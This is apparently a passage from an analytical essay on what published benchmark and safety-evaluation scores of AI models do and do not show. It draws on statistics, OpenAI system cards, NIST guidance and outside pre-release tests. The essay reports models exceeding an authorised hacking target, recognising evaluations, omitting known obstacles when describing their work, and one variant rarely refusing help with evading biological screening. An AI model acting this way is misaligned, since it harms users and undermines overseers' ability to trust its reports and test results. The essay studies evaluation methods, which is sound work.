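which means that the measured scores $M$ of a set of models $F$, together with the assumptions $A$, imply the inference $I$. They advise researchers to state the inference, list what it requires, look for evidence on each assumption, and then narrow the claim to what the evidence supports.

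Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions for claiming that one model will beat another on further questions of the same kind. The test items must be independent of the models, so nobody may have trained either model on them. The items must also be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. They add that, under these conditions, scores can even show that certain learning algorithms or architectures lead to lower error on that problem than their competitors do.

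That last step also requires some knowledge of run-to-run variation, because their three conditions all concern the test items. The step is safer for traditional benchmarks, which came with a shared training set, because competitors then differed mainly in their methods. For released language models, the requirements grow with the claim:

| Claim based on published scores | What it requires |
|---|---|
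| Model C will beat model D on more questions like these | Freiesleben and Zezulka's three conditions |
| C will still beat D after both have practised | Practice that suits both models and leaves neither with more to gain |
| C's recipe is better than D's on this test | The three conditions, no unreported selection of the best variant, and a gap that is large compared with run-to-run variation |
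| One ingredient explains why C's recipe is better | All the conditions for comparing recipes, and no other difference between the recipes that affects the score |

Outsiders can often gather evidence for the first two claims by testing the models themselves. To evaluate the claim about recipes, they need to know how many variants each developer tried and how much the scores varied. Published scores alone almost never support the claim about an ingredient, which is the one that would save the training head an experiment.

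### What released models are a sample of

A complete count of the released models is enough for a manager choosing one of them. For claims about training, the same models are a sample of what developers produced and decided to release, under pressure to score well.

Published models aren't independent draws from the training process. Of the 61 models that Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt ranked, 26 belong to the Qwen family, and 13 of those are further-trained versions of the other 13. Ruan and colleagues' 77 models come from only 21 families. Developers also copy each other, so a newly popular training ingredient tends to appear alongside everything else that changed that year. And they are unlikely to release a run that went badly, which makes training recipes look more reliable than they are.

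A sample of this kind can support predictions about future releases, as long as developers keep working and choosing what to release in much the same way. It usually contains one published checkpoint for each recipe and model size, so it provides very little information about how much results would vary if a run were repeated. If a rival's ingredient looks promising on the leaderboard, the training head still has to train models with and without it to test it.

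## Documents: what reports and rules conclude from a tested model

When developers publish scores, they also interpret them, and in a launch announcement they can claim much more than the test measured. Deming's resistor example helps sort such claims.

In his November 1940 lecture, Deming reproduced a National Bureau of Standards certificate that gave a resistor's measured value as 9.9999 ohms at 25°C. The certificate also stated that this value was correct to within 0.005 per cent, allowing for normal changes over time. If an instrument was too poor for anyone to risk such a prediction, the Bureau could issue a report, which gave only the measurement.

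Neither kind of document was about the factory, so a buyer who wanted to know whether its next batch would be as good had to test more of its resistors. AI documents contain claims of all three kinds: what a checkpoint did in a test, how it will behave in use, and how well a training method works.

### Claims in four OpenAI documents

Several examples come from OpenAI's publications in the second half of 2026. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is the safety report on three models from July. *GPT-6 Astra* and *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied a stronger model in September, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced its successor in November.

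| Document | Claim | What the claim concerns | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September launch page | "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" | The checkpoint in a test | The score |
| OpenAI, July system card | About 8.6 of every 100,000 answers will break the harassment rule | The checkpoint in future use | Replayed conversations, with an estimate of error |
| OpenAI, November announcement | "Both models deliver better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens" | Two checkpoints in future use | Scores and costs beside those of other models |
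| OpenAI, September safety overview | "new robustness safety training techniques" made the model harder to misuse | The training method | Tests of the finished model |

None of the evidence in the last column comes from training another model with the same recipe. OpenAI may have repeated some runs without publishing the results.

### A forecast with an error estimate

The July forecast comes closest to the Bureau's certificate, because OpenAI gave a numerical estimate of future behaviour and estimated how far off that number might be. The researchers drew a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, from users who allowed this. They removed the last answer in each conversation, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one, and used automatic labelling to find answers that broke OpenAI's content rules.

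To estimate the error, OpenAI put GPT-5.5 through the same procedure and compared the simulated rates with the rates in its real conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be estimated as 12 or 8.3. OpenAI relied on an older model because nobody could yet observe GPT-5.6 Sol in public use, much as the Bureau had relied on its experience with similar resistors.

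OpenAI also compared simulations of the two models and found statistically significant changes in two categories. Forbidden sexual content rose from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent of answers, and forbidden responses about mental health fell from 0.03 to 0.02 per cent. The researchers used a 10 per cent significance level and did not correct for the number of categories, so comparing ten categories in which nothing had changed could produce one false alarm on average.

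OpenAI had published forecasts for GPT-5.5 too, but wrote that it couldn't fairly compare them with what happened because it had since changed the simulation too much. It reported that such forecasts were highly correlated with real outcomes in separate research, though changes in how people use ChatGPT can make them less accurate.

The help-desk manager could copy this method by replaying last month's customer conversations with each candidate model. For the training head, the error estimate leaves out variation between runs. A second run of the GPT-5.6 recipe might produce a model with a different harassment rate.

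### Laboratory conditions and ordinary use

The September launch page lists about 40 test results for GPT-6 Astra. Each is the highest score across the "effort" settings, which control how much the model reasons before it answers. A customer who chooses a cheaper setting may get worse results. If several settings are about equally good, picking the highest score also raises the reported result slightly by chance. In the July system card, OpenAI instead showed how performance changed with effort, which is more useful to a buyer.

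OpenAI ran its tests in a research environment or through its programming interface, and warned that ChatGPT may give slightly different output. Reported scores can also be wrong. Less than three weeks after the launch, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluations.

OpenAI also told customers that they could "delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". Its evidence included a new test that gives a model a difficult or impossible hacking task and checks whether the model goes beyond the authorised target. Without the safeguards used in the public product, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. A result of zero doesn't rule out the behaviour, because a model that goes beyond the target 3 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of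 never doing so in a test of 100 independent cases.

A model may behave differently when it is being tested. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. The two models scored similarly on most alignment tests, which check whether a model respects its users' intentions and limits. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI is losing ground, because such scores become more misleading as models get better at recognising tests.

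That conclusion assumes that models behave better when they recognise a test. Signs of recognition don't show how large this effect is. Replayed real conversations should reduce the problem because they look like ordinary use, but they can't show what a model would do in situations users have not yet created.

### From a better model to a better recipe

The main figure in OpenAI's November launch comes from Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on the test and cost less than a third as much to run.

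A customer choosing between the two models can use that comparison directly, but the 5.2-point gap is less convincing as evidence about the recipes. If each recipe had a run-to-run standard deviation of 2 points, as assumed earlier for A and B, the 95 per cent margin for the gap would be ±5.5 points before adding any item-sampling error. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the margin would be ±2.8 and the gain would be clear. The true standard deviation could differ from both figures, because the published experiments with repeated runs used much smaller models. If OpenAI made the new model by training the old one further, the two would share some of their random variation, and the margin would be narrower.

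Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, whose result excludes nine tasks that used a fallback model. The two percentages therefore don't cover quite the same tasks, and the exclusion could have raised or lowered Fable's score, depending on how hard those nine tasks were.

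Some of the gains in September were far larger. OpenAI built a hacking test from software flaws of the previous three months, so that older training data was unlikely to contain them. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5 per cent. GPT-6 Astra also led on the other four hacking tests in the launch results. In his lecture, Deming argued that confidence in a measured value comes from many different kinds of experiment, because repeating one method shows only how consistent that method is. By this standard, the claim that GPT-6 Astra is better at hacking is well supported. A gap of 33.5 points is very unlikely to come from luck in training, so the new recipe as a whole is probably better at producing this skill.

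The fall in overstepping from 48 per cent to zero is weaker evidence about the recipe, even though it is larger. Overstepping could depend on a general habit that appears in only some runs, like the default answer of "unknown" in the Greek study. The result still describes the released checkpoint, but only another run could show how reliably the recipe prevents overstepping.

A large gain also doesn't show which part of the training recipe caused it. OpenAI credited GPT-6 Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from "the composition of our pre-training data to our grading during reinforcement learning". In a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's own staff, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That many tasks should allow a precise comparison of the two checkpoints, but they can't separate the effect of the data from that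 of the grading. OpenAI would need models trained with one change and without the other to do that, and the overview describes neither such models nor repeated runs.

The July system card has one result that involves several new checkpoints. OpenAI found that they handled most kinds of forbidden content about as well as earlier models did, but did worse on gore. On difficult requests for graphic violence, GPT-5.5 gave an acceptable answer 80.0 per cent of the time, while the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, did so 70.8, 60.0 and 58.5 per cent of the time.

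All of these percentages are multiples of 1/65, so the test may have had only 65 conversations. If so, and if the errors are independent, the margin for each gap is about ±15 points. Sol's fall of 9.2 points could then be chance, but the falls of 20 and 21.5 points are too large for that. An unusually lucky score for GPT-5.5 probably doesn't explain the falls, because three earlier models had scored between 80.0 and 87.7 per cent. All three new models did worse, so a plausible cause is something they share, such as data or a later training stage. Three models give better evidence about the training than one checkpoint would, but they aren't repeat runs of one recipe, because OpenAI designed them to differ in capability and cost.

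### How often research papers report variation

Research papers usually make claims about methods, so they need repeated runs more than product announcements do. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) calls a test "learner-centric" when researchers use the trained model to judge the learning algorithm or its data, and "application-centric" when they want to know how the model will work where people will use it. The training head needs the first kind of test, and the help-desk manager needs the second.

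To see what researchers reported, Hutchinson and colleagues drew 200 papers at random from the proceedings of three leading conferences. Five contained no evaluation of a machine-learning model. The other 195 break down as follows:

| Conference and years | Papers | Gave error bars | Reported statistical significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL (language), 2017–2021 | 97 | 10 | 24 |
| CVPR (computer vision), 2019–2021 | 73 | 6 | 0 |
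| MICCAI (medical images), 2021 | 25 | 10 | 7 |
| Total | 195 | 26 | 31 |

Hutchinson and colleagues found that only 13 per cent of the papers gave error bars of any kind. They counted confidence intervals and variation across runs together, so at most 13 per cent reported how much results varied between training runs. Some researchers may have trained their models several times and published only the average. Papers often called a method "significantly better" in the everyday sense, without a statistical test.

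The survey was an enumerative study of particular conference volumes, with a proper frame and random selection, and its results hold for those volumes. Applying the results to papers written in 2026 would be an analytic use, and researchers' habits may have changed since 2021.

### A method's score and its released checkpoint

*ConvMemory v2* (Pan, 2026), a small project from June, keeps the two kinds of score separate. It describes a program that helps a chatbot find the right passage from earlier conversations. An older program, v1, picks ten stored passages, and v2 reorders them. The main score, the mean reciprocal rank, is an average over all questions. A question earns 1 if the right passage comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on.

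Pan trained v2 with five seeds and reported an average of 0.6560, compared with 0.5824 for v1, but didn't save the five checkpoints. Pan later trained a new checkpoint with one of those seeds and released it. The paper states that 0.6560 is an estimate for the method and that nobody measured the released checkpoint separately. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.009, as Pan estimates, a user who tests the released checkpoint in the same way should expect a score between about 0.64 and 0.67.

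For another experiment, Pan trained v2 again with five seeds, and this time the average was 0.6677. Pan describes the gap of 0.0117 as about 1.3 standard deviations. That compares a gap between two averages with the spread of single runs, although averages of five vary less. If 0.009 is the standard deviation of single runs, the standard error of the gap is

$$0.009\sqrt{\frac15+\frac15}=0.0057,$$

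so the gap is about two standard errors. Chance in training could still explain it, but so could some small difference between the two experiments.

The gap affects some of the paper's claims. Pan gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.0645 to 0.0827 for v2's lead over v1, from resampling the questions. The lead is 0.0853 when the second set of runs is compared with the same v1 score, which is outside that interval. Resampling the questions left out some of the variation between training runs, as it does for a single checkpoint.

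v2's lead over v1 is about eight times the standard deviation between runs, which is strong evidence that v2 is better. But a much larger sorting model, given the same ten passages, scores 0.6623, which is better than v2's first average and worse than its second. Even ten training runs aren't enough to tell whether v2 or the larger model is the better method.

### NIST's draft guidance

Official guidance could encourage evaluators to say which kind of claim a score supports. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft called AI 800-2 in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft's voluntary practices cover three stages: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. A companion NIST report, AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy.

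Deming's distinction is most relevant at the stage of defining the objective. An evaluator who wants to choose a model for a help desk needs test items that resemble customers' questions, while one who wants to choose a training method also needs several checkpoints from each method.

NIST expects good evaluations to "inform AI procurement and implementation decisions". These decisions are about models that already exist, so variation between training runs is not a central concern. The intended readers also include developers. They could follow the same practices to compare training recipes, but would have to add repeated training runs. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective, and has asked for comments on when other methods are more useful.

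### Relying on an earlier model's assessment

Testing every new model in full is slow, so a developer may want to rely on the assessment of an earlier one. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses this for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a model already assessed. Relying on the earlier assessment is easy to justify for an exact copy used in the same way, but for a new checkpoint the developer needs evidence that the two are alike in the ways that matter for safety.

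A shared recipe doesn't guarantee this, and neither do similar scores on a few tests. A developer who compared two of the 25 BERT checkpoints by accuracy alone could have missed a large difference in gender bias.

Judging a new model by its predecessor would have misled OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. On 3 September, the company released GPT-6 Astra and called it "our most aligned model". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that on 28 September the company confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, for safety reasons. According to Rojas, OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but internal tests showed that it fell short of the company's safety and alignment standards. A change in the training recipe or chance in the training run could have caused the failure, but either way OpenAI learned of it by testing the new model.

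One failure shows that a good result for one model doesn't guarantee a good result for the next, even when the same company makes both within a few weeks. It isn't enough to estimate how often a successor is less safe, especially since companies don't always announce the models they decide not to release.

GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, resembled GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but Mowshowitz reports that it more often left out known obstacles when describing its work. OpenAI also saw weaker resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and adjusted how readily the model refuses high-risk requests. An average over all the tests could have hidden both differences.

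Models released together can also differ. Under OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities, GPT-6.2 Astra reached the "High" level for AI self-improvement, while the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did not.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes another difference between GPT-6 Astra and its successor, found in outside tests of whether the models would help people evade biological screening. The testers tried several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that used the same checkpoint with different safeguards. With the external filters off, earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra had tended to refuse, but an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely did. After the testers reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

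Every variant with the full public safeguards refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the weakness. The GPT-6 Astra results would also have been misleading, because they suggested the model itself would refuse. SecureBio received access to the new model on 26 October and delivered its preliminary findings four days later.
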